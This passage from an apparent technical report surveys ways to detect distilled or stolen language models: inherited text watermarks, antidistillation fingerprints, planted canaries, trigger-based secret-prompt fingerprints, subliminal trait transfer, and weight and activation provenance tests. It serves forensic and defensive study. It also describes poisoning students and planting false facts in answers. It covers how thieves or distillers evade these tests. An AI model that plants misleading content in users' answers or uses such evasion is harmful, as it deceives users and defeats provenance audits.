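Later experiments found the same inheritance with other watermarks and with reasoning traces. *TextSeal* (2026) compares three watermarks, including Google DeepMind's SynthID, and detects all three in students. The strongest result had a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹⁰, although the auditor had the exact traces the student had trained on. *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports that students learned mathematics about as well from marked traces as from clean ones, so poorer results would not alert a developer to the mark. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the teacher only scored students' answers, but a mark hidden in the scores still passed to the students through the form of their answers and their ways of solving problems.

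### Why the key gives a clean null hypothesis

When Chen and Du calculated a p-value from 50 comparison models, the result depended on how well those models represented an innocent suspect. With a watermark, the probability comes from the random choice of key. If the suspect already exists when the provider draws its key, the way it spreads probability over the vocabulary after any given words is already fixed. A random green list containing a quarter of the vocabulary will then capture, on average, a quarter of that probability.

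An independently trained model has no tendency to favour the tokens that a secret random number selected, even if it closely resembles the teacher. The auditor needs neither an earlier version of the suspect nor an estimate of how similar unrelated models are.

Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, turn this into a formal test. Their null hypothesis is that the suspect's output is independent of the key. The auditor collects n contexts, each ending in a different sequence of tokens so that the green lists are independent, and calculates g, the suspect's average probability of producing a green token. Under the null hypothesis, g should be close to γ. If it is higher, the p-value is at most

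p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

The formula follows from Hoeffding's inequality. Let t be the excess, g − γ. For any positive number s, the chance that the total excess over n contexts reaches nt is at most the average value of exp(s × total excess) divided by exp(snt). Because the contexts are independent, that average is a product of n separate averages. Each of these is at most exp(s²/8), since a probability lies between 0 and 1. The bound is therefore exp(ns²/8 − snt), which is smallest when s = 4t, giving exp(−2nt²).

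Suppose γ is 0.25 and the suspect's green share is 0.27, an excess of 0.02. With 10,000 contexts, the exponent is −2 × 10,000 × 0.02², or −8, and p is about 0.0003. With 1,000 contexts, the exponent is −0.8 and p is about 0.45, so the same excess is no evidence. An auditor looking for an excess half as large needs four times as many contexts to reach the same p-value.

The bound is cautious. If the auditor samples one token in each of the 10,000 contexts, the usual normal approximation gives a p-value of about 0.000002 for the same excess. The bound's larger p-value favours the suspect, which is appropriate for an accusation. But the bound holds only if the provider picked the key at random and fixed the key and the contexts before looking at the results. A provider that tried many keys and reported the best one could get a low p-value for any model.

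### From harming students to marking them

A plain green-list watermark favours every green token equally, whether or not a student is likely to learn from it. Xu and colleagues choose the tokens more deliberately, using a technique from *Antidistillation Sampling*. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) originally developed the technique to make a teacher's reasoning traces useful to customers but harmful to any student trained on them.

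The provider doesn't know what the student will be, so it uses a proxy student, a small model that stands in for the real one. Ideally, the provider would take every possible next token, train the proxy on it for one step, and measure how much worse the proxy became at a task such as mathematics. This would be far too slow. Savani and colleagues instead make one copy of the proxy and shift its weights slightly, by an amount ε, in the direction that most increases its errors. They then score each token by

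Δ = (log probability under the worse copy − log probability under the proxy) / ε

A token has a positive score, Δ, if the worse copy assigns it a higher probability, and training a student on that token should move the student towards the worse copy. The teacher picks its next token using its own log-probabilities plus λΔ, where λ sets the strength of the watermark.

In Savani and colleagues' experiments, the proxy was a Qwen model and the actual student a Llama model, so the effect carried over to a design the provider had not anticipated. The teacher could keep 70% accuracy while its traces left the student worse than it had been before distillation. Making the teacher's word choice more random did the same damage only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that the technique can also leave flaws in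 a trace that are visible to customers, such as a switch to another language halfway through an English problem.

The same calculation can push a student towards any measurable behaviour. Xu and colleagues replaced the proxy's errors with its total probability of producing a green token, L. After some simplification, the score for a token to which the proxy gives probability q becomes

Δ = q(1 − L) if the token is green, and Δ = −qL if it is red

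The simplification treats changes to different tokens' scores as equally easy for a student to learn. This is exactly true only if training changes just the student's last layer. With the simplification, the provider needs to run the proxy only once per token.

Suppose the proxy considers three words possible, two of them green, so that L is 0.6 + 0.1, or 0.7.

| Word | Proxy's probability | List | Plain green list adds | Fingerprint adds |
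|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.6 | Green | δ | 0.18λ |
| thus | 0.3 | Red | 0 | −0.21λ |
| hence | 0.1 | Green | δ | 0.03λ |

The plain green list favours "so" and "hence" equally, but the fingerprint favours "so" six times as strongly as "hence", because a student is more likely to pick up a word to which it already assigns a reasonable probability. Where the proxy is almost certain of the next token, as it might be mid-calculation, all the scores are close to zero and the teacher's text hardly changes.

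### Measured error rates

Xu and colleagues compared this fingerprint with the plain green list on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), conversations (OASST1) and short programming tasks (MBPP). They used a teacher with 7 billion weights to generate answers with each kind of mark at various strengths. They then trained students with 3 billion weights on those answers and tested them on new text from the teacher. On all three datasets, the fingerprint was easier to detect than the green list at the same quality of teacher output. On GSM8K, the p-value was 0.01 for the fingerprint and 0.09 for the green list.

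A p-value of 0.01 is weak compared with those of Sander and colleagues, but differences between the experiments explain much of the gap. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their mathematics students for a single pass through 7,473 answers, training only a small set of added weights, and their p-values come from the cautious bound. Their new test text also answered the same questions as the training text, so an auditor who had to guess the questions might get a weaker result. When the auditor had the exact training text, the advantage over the plain green list largely disappeared on the programming tasks, and on mathematics it disappeared when the student's design differed from the proxy's.

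A provider may prefer to mark only the requests that look like attempts at extraction, so that other customers get unmarked text. Xu and colleagues simulated this by mixing marked and unmarked answers in the students' training data. Detection became harder as the marked share fell. The fingerprint kept its advantage at most proportions, but at the lowest ones neither method left much detectable signal.

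The error rates come from tests on 100 students trained on marked mathematics answers and 100 trained on unmarked ones. In the most realistic version, the auditor saw only the student's sampled tokens, and the student's design differed from the proxy's. At a threshold that flagged none of the students trained on unmarked answers, the test caught 55% of those trained on answers marked with the fingerprint and 24% of those trained on answers marked with the plain green list.

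Zero false positives among 100 students is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%, so that result alone would not justify a serious accusation. The bound provides a stronger guarantee, and Xu and colleagues checked it against the same students. At every threshold, the share of unmarked students with a p-value below the threshold was no higher than the threshold itself.

The unmarked students were all distilled from the same teacher and were probably as similar to it as the marked ones, and the test correctly found no mark in them. This is good evidence that the test responds to the key rather than to general resemblance. It also means that the test cannot detect distillation from text that the provider didn't mark. Even among the students with the fingerprint, the test missed 45%, so a negative result does not rule out distillation.

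### The costs and the remaining explanations

The fingerprint in that experiment was strong enough to lower the teacher's accuracy on the mathematics problems to 67%, compared with about 80% at a weaker setting. In the experiment on partial marking, accuracy was 52%. Few customers would accept that from a leading model. Weaker watermarks reduce quality much less. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) reports no effect on quality in internal tests and cites a trial in which users of Google's Gemini rated marked and unmarked answers equally. A weaker watermark may still pass to the student when a developer trains on millions of answers, because the student is then trained on each sequence more often, but nobody appears to have published a test of this on a commercial model.

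A low p-value shows only that marked text reached the suspect model, and it may have come from the web. The web becomes a more plausible source as providers mark more text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that companies using Claude to clean up or translate their own press releases could add Claude's watermark to them.

Anthropic states that neither the watermark nor its key contains information about users, so the test can't connect a student to particular accounts either. A provider could narrow the possibilities by using a separate key for requests it already suspects. Only a few accounts would have received text marked with that key, and if a student favoured the tokens that key favours, ordinary web pages would be a much harder explanation to support.

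If only the provider has the watermark key, the accuser runs the test and everyone else has to trust the result. Publishing the key would let others repeat the test, but it would also make the watermark useless for future text. The provider could instead deposit a copy with an independent auditor before any dispute begins, which would also prevent it from choosing a convenient key afterwards. Later processing can weaken a watermark, and outsiders can imitate one, so the auditor should look for other evidence whether or not the test detects the watermark.

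### Which providers mark their text

Most providers have introduced text watermarks to comply with the law, not because of distillation. The EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content since 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Google has watermarked text from Gemini since 2024 (Every, *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*).

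Anthropic applies a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID worldwide. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists support in current models and many older ones, including when customers reach them through Anthropic's API or other companies' cloud services. This coverage matters because large-scale distillers usually collect text through such interfaces. Anthropic offers its detector to regulators, independent researchers and some other organisations in a private preview. However, the detector checks passages of text, while a sensitive test of whether a suspect model has inherited the watermark needs a score for each token the model predicts.

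OpenAI's coverage is narrower. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the company is adding its watermark, textGrain, to ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, while API customers anywhere in the world can choose to turn it on. A developer collecting training data without permission has no reason to do so. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) gives a detection rate of about 80% for 200-token passages, with a target of 1% false positives. That rate applies to marked text and doesn't measure how often the test would catch a student. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes both watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

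Anthropic's watermark can't help settle the best-known dispute, which is over where Moonshot's Kimi K3 came from. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, while Anthropic began watermarking with Claude models launched on or after 2 August and added older ones later. Any Claude text in Kimi K3's original training data would therefore predate the watermark.

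## Canaries and other planted responses

A canary is a single distinctive item, such as a meaningless number or an invented fact, that a provider plants in some of its model's answers. The item is so unusual that another model could hardly produce it without having trained on it, and an auditor may need only a few questions to detect it. A watermark slightly biases word choice throughout the provider's text, and an auditor needs thousands of tokens to detect one that another model has inherited.

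### An exact p-value from unreleased items

Suppose a provider plants a nine-digit number and later finds that a suspect model gives it a high probability. This could be an accident, because any model gives some numbers a higher probability than others. To rule out accidents, the provider can generate 1,000 equivalent numbers beforehand, choose one at random to release, and keep the other 999 secret. The auditor later measures the suspect model's loss on all 1,000 and ranks them from lowest to highest.

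If the suspect never trained on the released item, the draw could not have affected the ranking, so the item is equally likely to be in any of the 1,000 places. The p-value for finishing in place k is

p = k / 1,000

If a model had no exposure to the canary, the canary has at most a 1/1,000 chance of ranking first among the 1,000 candidates and at most a 1/100 chance of ranking in the top ten. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) prove the general rule in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. However strongly a model prefers some items, at most k can be in its top k, so an item drawn at random from N has at most a k/N chance of being among them. Chen and Du compare against other models, but the 999 comparisons here are short strings, which take very little compute to score.

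The rule holds only if releasing the item had no effect on the rest of the suspect's training data. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem by imagining that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and that "Leo Osborne" was equally likely. A model trained on none of the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because encyclopedias, reviews and fan pages repeat the name. A random string is safer because nobody has a reason to quote it.

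### From private data to reasoning traces

Canaries began as a way for developers to check their own models for privacy leaks. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news and trained a network on it. The network gave that sentence a higher probability than any version with a different number. The second most probable version differed by one digit and was about 15 times less likely.

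Copyright holders could use the same idea against other people's models. In 2024, Meeus and colleagues proposed "copyright traps", distinctive sequences that an author repeats in a document before publishing it, but their method had no rank test and therefore no guaranteed false positive rate. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, added the random draw. They found that longer strings and strings that appeared in more documents were easier to detect, though adding documents beyond about 200 helped little. They also tested BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, on random-looking codes already in its training data, and could reliably detect those that had occurred at least 90 times. A provider would therefore probably need to plant the same canary in many answers.

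Researchers have since applied the idea to distillation. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) used a second model to rewrite 10% of a teacher's reasoning traces on school mathematics. The rewritten traces included an arbitrary equation, x137 = 666, but kept the same answers. The researchers trained three students on the traces and then prompted each one to complete "x137 =". The table shows the share of 100 trials in which they detected the canary, with 5 or 20 questions per trial.

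| Student | Detected with 5 questions | Detected with 20 questions | False alarms with 5 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 100% | 100% | 0% and 2% |
| Llama, 3 billion weights | 55% | 99% | 0% and 0% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 98% | 100% | 0% and 0% |

The canary remained detectable when the distiller paraphrased the traces, and even when the distiller deleted the three tokens on either side of every equals sign. Both measures made the students worse at mathematics.

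The false alarm rates come from 100 repeated trials on one undistilled model, so they don't show how often other innocent models would trigger a false alarm. Also, 666 is a famous number that a model might produce for other reasons. Choosing the number at random would solve both problems. If the provider picks it at random from 1,000 three-digit numbers, an independent model's single answer has at most a 1/1,000 chance of matching it, and the chance that at least one of 20 answers matches is at most 20/1,000. These bounds hold even if the auditor has no access to token probabilities.

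The students also saw the canary unusually often. They made four training passes over roughly 5,200 traces, about 520 of which contained the equation. A developer that mixes one provider's answers with millions of others would dilute the canary far more.

### Why secret questions rarely survive distillation

Many planted fingerprints are instead meant to recognise copied weights. The owner fine-tunes its model to give a fixed reply to a secret prompt, such as a string of random characters. Anyone who copies the weights also copies the reply, so the owner can check a suspect model by sending it the prompt.

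A distiller copies only the model's answers to the prompts it sends, so if it never asks the secret question, its training data contains no example of the planted reply. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, using teachers that refused almost every request containing a secret combination of common words. Students trained on the teachers' ordinary text refused such requests 1.1% of the time on average, compared with 0.75% before training.

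Students trained to match the teacher's token probabilities on ordinary instructions, however, refused between 19% and 85.5% of the requests containing the secret words. The full probabilities evidently carried information about the hidden rule that the written answers did not. A model distilled from text alone would therefore probably not acquire the fingerprint.

A secret question with a fixed reply can help distinguish stolen weights from distillation. If a suspect model gives the reply, copied weights are a more likely explanation than distillation, unless the service is forwarding the question to the original model. If the model doesn't give the reply, distillation is still possible.

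### PROSE

A fingerprint can pass through distillation only if it appears in answers that a distiller would collect anyway. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, designed one called PROSE that marks the structure of a model's concluding sentences on a chosen subject. For school mathematics, they used four structures. One links a calculation to its numerical result, as in "After combining the amounts, the result comes to 42". The wording can vary as long as the relations between the parts stay the same.

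Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 mathematical answers that ended in these structures and 500 ordinary answers on other subjects. The marked model used the structures in 98 of 100 answers to new mathematical questions and in none of its answers on five tests in other subjects. They then used it as the teacher.

Each student trained on the teacher's answers to 1,000 prompts, a mix of school mathematics problems and general instructions. Sun and colleagues then gave each student 100 new mathematics questions, along with 100 general instructions as a control.

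| Mathematics in the distillation data | Mathematical answers with the fingerprint | Control answers with the fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 5% | 57 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 10% | 78 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 20% | 82 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 40% | 89 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 60% | 92 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 80% | 93 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The threshold for detection was 22 answers out of 100, so 50 mathematical answers in the training data were more than enough. Sun and colleagues also tried five earlier fingerprints and detected none of them in any student. Four depended on secret questions or conversations. The fifth was a green-list watermark restricted to mathematics, and it may have been too faint for a student to learn from at most 800 mathematical answers.

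To set the threshold, Sun and colleagues asked three unmarked models 100 mathematical questions each and found no matches. To allow for the small samples, they assumed a true rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. They then used Hoeffding's inequality, as in the watermark test, to find a count that an unmarked model would reach with a probability of at most 0.001:

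100 × 0.0295 + √(50 × ln 1,000) ≈ 2.95 + 18.58 ≈ 21.5

which they rounded up to 22.

This guarantee is weaker than a rank test's, because it assumes that every innocent model uses the structures about as rarely as those three did. The medical version of PROSE shows how this assumption can fail, because unmarked models matched its structures in 6 to 10 of 100 answers. Repeating the calculation with 10 matches gives a threshold of about 35. Sun and colleagues ran the distillation experiment only for mathematics, where 57 matches would pass either threshold. An owner could get a firmer guarantee by drawing the structures at random from a large collection and checking whether the suspect model favours them over the unused ones.

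The fingerprint did not appear in the student in the table's top row, which learned from the marked teacher but had no mathematics in its training data. A provider therefore has to mark answers in a subject that distillers want. The fingerprint is also only in the concluding sentence, so a distiller who suspected this could delete or rewrite that sentence before training. Sun and colleagues did not test students trained on rewritten answers.

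### Subliminal learning

A student can also pick up a trait that is never mentioned in its training text. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their procedure. The researchers instruct a teacher to show some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and have it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tune a student on the numbers alone. The student sometimes answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked for its favourite animal.

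The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student start from the same base model. A simplified calculation shows why. Let the teacher's weights differ from the base model's by a small change Δ. Its raw scores on the number lists then change by about JΔ, where J records how much each score responds to each weight. A student that starts from the same base and learns to match those scores takes a first step in the direction JᵀJΔ. The inner product of that step with Δ is

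Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. Matching the numbers therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, and the trait may come along with them. A student with a different starting point has a different J, so the argument no longer applies.

Researchers disagree about what causes the effect in real language models. According to Mansurov and colleagues, one later study attributes it to a small set of tokens at which the trait changes the teacher's choice, and another to a single direction in the model's internal states. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compares the teacher to a random network that turns its bias into arbitrary changes in the numbers, which only a student with nearly the same internal structure can turn back into the bias. This would explain why shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text removes the effect. *Subliminal Learning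 is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. That explanation is hard to check for the GPT models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Auditors therefore cannot assume that filtering mentions of a trait out of a teacher's text will keep the student from inheriting it. The provider of an open model might use such inherited traits to trace students that other developers build on the same base. This would be of little use to the owner of a closed model, because a rival normally starts from its own base. If the rival's model shares an odd preference with the teacher, it more likely picked up the preference from ordinary text that expresses it than through subliminal learning. In either case, the absence of the trait is little evidence that no distillation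 occurred, since transfer is unreliable even from a shared base and varies a great deal from one preferred animal to another.

Knowledge may pass between models more easily than preferences do. Mansurov and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher on a set of science questions, had it generate number sequences, and trained a smaller Qwen model on those sequences. The student scored 56.3% on separate questions from the same test, compared with 47.4% for a student whose teacher had not been trained on the science questions. The teacher and student differ in size, so they cannot have started with identical weights, though models from the same family may have similar structures. Gemma students gained almost nothing on the same test, so the result is not yet a dependable basis for an audit.

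### Filters, honest users and leaks

A canary has to get through the developer's data cleaning. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of planted item: identical copies of a 100-token passage, random strings of ten characters, and differently worded descriptions of "Heritage Pie", an invented Argentine dessert containing pheasant, okra and papaya. A standard filter for repeated text removed about half of the copies of the passage but missed the random strings because they were too short. A filter designed to find planted items, which looked for phrases with an unusual combination of frequency and loss, easily picked out the passage and the strings but not the descriptions.

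The planted details about the invented dessert also survived some further training. Cui and colleagues added 1,000 descriptions of the dessert to the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model, then fine-tuned the model on trivia questions. Afterwards, it gave the planted details in 76.5% of its answers about the dessert. But one round of fine-tuning on trivia is much milder than the long reinforcement learning that commercial models go through.

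Plausible canaries get past filters more easily, but they are also more likely to mislead people and to spread. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) tests five subtle kinds, including the false claim that "quantum-resistant hashing uses the Weinberg transform". Detection rates were only 51% to 60%. A customer who asked about cryptography might believe the claim, or publish it. Other developers could then collect it from the web, and the rank test would flag models that had never trained on the provider's answers. A random string is less likely to spread, but a customer may still wonder why it is there. Accuracy scores do not capture these problems. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the teacher's accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.0% because the rewriting model corrected some mistakes, even though a tenth of the traces contained an equation unrelated to the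 problem.

A provider can avoid affecting most customers by planting canaries only in answers to accounts it already suspects, which fits official advice to alter responses to suspected distillers. Some of those accounts will belong to honest users, so a harmless string is better than a false fact. The provider can also give each account its own canary. This would link a student model to the account that collected its training data, which a watermark with a single key cannot do. However, testing more accounts increases the chance of a false match, which is up to 5% for 50 accounts with a p-value threshold of 1/1,000 each.

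Planting many canaries can also make the results harder to interpret. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) finds that adding new canaries can change how strongly a model appears to have memorised the existing ones, and that apparent memorisation also depends heavily on how a canary presents its secret in the training text. Failing to detect a canary in a model is therefore weak evidence that the developer did not use the account's answers.

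An auditor who queries the suspect model through its developer's service reveals the canary to that developer, who can then block the question or remove the item from future training data. If the weights are available, the auditor should run the test privately. If not, the provider should keep some canaries in reserve and stop planting canaries before the test. Otherwise, a service that forwards questions to the teacher could return a newly planted item.

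## Testing for copied weights, and what follows for weight security

Watermarks and canaries help only a provider that planted them in advance. An auditor who has the weights of both models can look for copying without them, because weights retain much of the pattern they had when training began. The auditor can use that pattern to check whether one model came from the other's weights, but not whether it learned from text the other generated.

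A developer who builds a model from scratch sets its weights to random numbers, which training then adjusts. Someone who fine-tunes stolen weights starts from the owner's trained weights and usually changes them only a little, so the two models' weights still match closely. A student model that learns from a teacher's text starts from its own random weights, and nothing in the text pushes them towards the teacher's arrangement.

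In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) explain why the starting point persists. Many different sets of weights produce exactly the same outputs. For example, a developer can rotate all of a model's internal representations and adjust the weights to compensate. Training moves the weights in directions that reduce errors, and a rotation that changes no output cannot reduce errors. Under idealised conditions, the finished model therefore keeps its original orientation. The most common training methods meet those conditions only approximately, but Zhang and Goldstein could still match models after trillions of tokens of further training.

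A model can start from one model's weights and be trained on another's answers. DeepSeek made several of its small distilled models by fine-tuning Alibaba's public Qwen models on R1's answers. *SELF* (2025), which computes a fingerprint from a model's weight matrices, measures a distance of 3.4 between the version with 7 billion weights and the Qwen mathematics model it was built from. The distance between Qwen2.5-7B and its programming version, which learned from a huge amount of additional code, is 21.0, and *SELF* still counts those two as related. A weight test on the DeepSeek model would therefore point to Qwen but would not reveal the training on R1's answers.

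### Reordering hidden units

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a test with exact p-values. The null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights. Two models that learned from the same data are independent in this sense, and so are a teacher and a student that learned only from the teacher's outputs.

The test relies on the thousands of hidden units in each layer. A hidden unit takes in the layer's input, computes a number and adds its contribution to the layer's output. If three units contribute 2, 5 and 1, the total is 8 in any order. Reordering the units therefore doesn't change what the model does, as long as each unit's incoming and outgoing weights move with it.

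The original order of the units is arbitrary because it depends on the random start. Standard training treats all units alike, so if units 1 and 7 had swapped starting numbers, they would have finished in each other's places. A reordered copy of a finished model is therefore as likely a result of training as the model itself. The auditor can make as many of these copies as they want for comparison, with almost no compute, whereas Chen and Du had to train 50 models.

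The auditor measures how similar the owner's weights are to the suspect's, position by position, and repeats the measurement with 99 reordered copies of the owner's model. If the suspect is independent, its weights are no more related to the original order than to any other, so the original is equally likely to take any place when all 100 are ranked by similarity. If the original is more similar to the suspect than all 99 copies are, the p-value is 1/100. The calculation requires an assumption only about how the owner trained its own model, so the owner does not have to trust the suspect's developer.

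Reaching a very small p-value this way would take a very large number of copies. Zhu and colleagues avoid that by pairing each unit in one model with its most similar counterpart in the other, using every unit once. For a fine-tuned copy, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. For an independent model, every pairing is equally likely. The auditor measures how well the order survives with a rank correlation:

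r = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and d is the difference between a unit's position and its partner's. If the partners of units 1 to 5 are units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, the squared differences add up to 2 and r is 0.9. If they are 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, the sum is 26 and r is −0.3. With thousands of units, even a weak correlation would be very unlikely to arise by chance, and a standard formula gives its p-value.

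Each layer gives a separate p-value, because the auditor can reorder its units without reordering those in other layers. The auditor combines the p-values by adding their natural logarithms and multiplying the sum by −2. For independent models, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per layer. For example, two layers with p-values of 0.05 each give a result of about 12.0 and a combined p-value of about 0.017.

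### The 210 pairs

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 public models with the same design as Llama-7B. Developers had trained six of them from scratch, and the other 15 were fine-tuned descendants of those six. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related and 141 were independent, and the test identified every related pair. For Llama 2 and four of its descendants, the p-values were below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest number that the software could represent at full precision. Developers had trained one of these descendants, Llemma, on 750 billion additional tokens, more than a third of Llama 2's original amount. For four independent models, the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.88.

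Comparing outputs did not distinguish Llama 2's descendants from independent models. CodeLlama was trained from Llama 2's weights, but its next-token probabilities were further from Llama 2's than those of two independent models were.

The most relevant result for convergent learning comes from two models that Zhu and colleagues trained with the same design and data, but with different random starts and data orders. They compared the models at four points in training with four versions of the weight test. The 16 p-values ranged from 0.027 to 0.93, about what one would expect from independent models. Similar training makes models' answers and internal representations look alike, but it evidently does not make their weights look copied.

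The test also showed that Miqu-70B, a model leaked from the French company Mistral, was not trained independently of Meta's Llama 2-70B. Comparing the two gave a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, while two other models of the same design gave 0.54 and 0.57.

A positive result does not show which model came first, or whether both came from a third. If the owner and the suspect each fine-tuned the same public model, the test will be positive even though neither copied the other's model. This problem does not arise if the owner trained its model from scratch and never released the weights.

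### Altered copies and different designs

A thief who knows about the test can defeat its basic version by reordering the hidden units after fine-tuning. The model works as before, but its units are no longer in the same order as the original's. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test for altered copies. In most modern language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, the gate and the up projection. The auditor pairs the two models' units once by gate activity and again by up-projection activity, then checks whether the two pairings agree.

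Suppose a thief moves units 1, 2 and 3 to positions 3, 1 and 2. Both pairings will then be 3, 1, 2, and their agreement reveals the copy. For an independent model, the two pairings should agree only by chance. The thief can't reorder the gate weights alone, because that would combine each gate with the wrong unit and change the model's output.

This version has no mathematical guarantee. But its results for the 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as real p-values would be, and its results for the related pairs were all practically zero.

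Zhu and colleagues then tried to fool the test. They took Vicuna, a descendant of Llama 2, replaced one layer's hidden units with twice as many new, randomly initialised ones, and trained these to imitate the old units' output. They did this separately for each of the 32 layers, and the test still detected the relationship every time. This imitation is a kind of distillation, but it requires the weights, because the new units learn from numbers inside the model that a student trained only on its text never receives.

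For models with other kinds of layer, the auditor first trains substitute layers of the usual kind and compares those. With this method, the test linked GPT-2 to DistilGPT2, a smaller model distilled from it, with a value of about 10⁻⁶³. The test probably found this link because DistilGPT2's developers built it from some of GPT-2's layers before training it, a common shortcut when the teacher's weights are available. If so, the result is not an exception to the rule that distillation leaves no trace in the weights.

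The test can also locate the copied parts. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by cutting down the larger Llama 3.1-8B, and the test identified which layers Meta had kept. In the first layer, the 8,192 hidden units that Meta kept were spread across the original 14,336. An auditor could use the same method to find a few stolen layers in an otherwise new model.

Zhang and Goldstein need only one table from each model, the embedding table, which gives every token its initial list of numbers. They look up the tokens that both vocabularies contain and calculate the rotation that best turns one model's lists into the other's. For a copy, this rotation should do almost nothing, or simply reorder the numbers. They find the reordering P closest to the rotation and compute a score s, which is d for a perfect match between lists of d numbers. The p-value is roughly

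p = d! × exp(−s²/2)

For a random rotation and any one reordering, s behaves much like a draw from a standard normal distribution, so exp(−s²/2) bounds the chance of a high score. The factor d! accounts for the auditor having picked the best of d! reorderings. With d = 4,096, the p-value falls below 1 only when s exceeds about 245. At s = 300, it is about e⁻¹⁵⁰⁰⁰. An unaltered copy would score 4,096.

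Zhang and Goldstein classified every pair of models correctly on LeaFBench, a public benchmark for such methods. They acknowledge that some combinations of alterations might still escape detection.

### The order of the training data

These tests all require the suspect model's weights, which a company that steals a closed model will probably not publish. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* presents a test that needs only the suspect model's outputs and the owner's record of the order in which it trained its model on the data.

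Language models remember recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. Developers normally shuffle their data, so the order is random and an independent model cannot reflect it. The owner measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each passage in a sample of the owner's training data. As in Rawat and colleagues' test, the owner corrects for easy passages with a reference model, here an unrelated one. If passages that came later in training still tend to have higher probabilities after this correction, the suspect probably derives from the owner's model.

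The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the owner needs many passages. The test statistic for a small correlation ρ over n passages is about ρ√n. With a correlation of 0.005, 10,000 passages give a statistic of 0.5 and a p-value of about 0.3, which provides no evidence. A million passages give a statistic of 5 and a p-value of about 0.0000003.

The paper tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models with public training records. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ for all but six of them. Three of the weakest results came from small models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so evading the test this way also made the models less capable. The test also revealed a probable labelling error. One Pythia model was documented as trained on data with duplicates removed, but its probabilities followed the order of the version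 with duplicates (p-value about 10⁻⁶⁰).

If the service does not return token probabilities, the owner can estimate them by sampling. In an experiment with OLMo, the researchers gave the model the first 16 tokens of each of three million training passages and checked whether the next token it produced matched the original. One sample per passage gave a p-value of 0.00016, and four gave 0.0000006. Querying eight million short passages would have cost about $180 at the May 2025 prices of GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap OpenAI model, but the suspect's developer might notice millions of fragments of someone else's training data.

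The random order is essential because the outputs of two independently trained models can agree closely. The researchers re-ran an earlier method that counts how often two models predict the same next token. Two independently trained Pythia models agreed 79.8% of the time, while one of them agreed with its own fine-tuned descendant only 77.1% of the time. The earlier method would have classified the independent pair as related, with a p-value of about 0.00001. The training-order test correctly classified them as independent because they had learned from nearly the same data but in different orders.

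*Blackbox Model Provenance* includes no tests on distilled students. Its null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the owner's training run, so a student distilled from the owner's model would also violate it. A model's own text also faintly reflects the order of its training data, though in one experiment the researchers needed several hundred thousand tokens or more to detect this. A student trained on billions of such tokens might inherit some of the pattern. A low p-value makes copied weights likely, but it does not rule out distillation as firmly as a match between the weights would.

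### Activation fingerprints

Some auditors compare the models' internal states instead of their weights. *REEF* feeds 200 statements from a test of truthfulness to both models and uses CKA to measure how similar their representations are at a middle layer. Reordering or rescaling the numbers in a representation doesn't change this score, so those changes can't disguise a copy from this test. Models derived from Llama 2 had an average score of 0.96 with the original, and unrelated models 0.24. The score was 0.996 for Llemma and above 0.92 for versions from which developers had removed many of the weights. The cosine similarity between the weights of these reduced versions and those of the original was zero.

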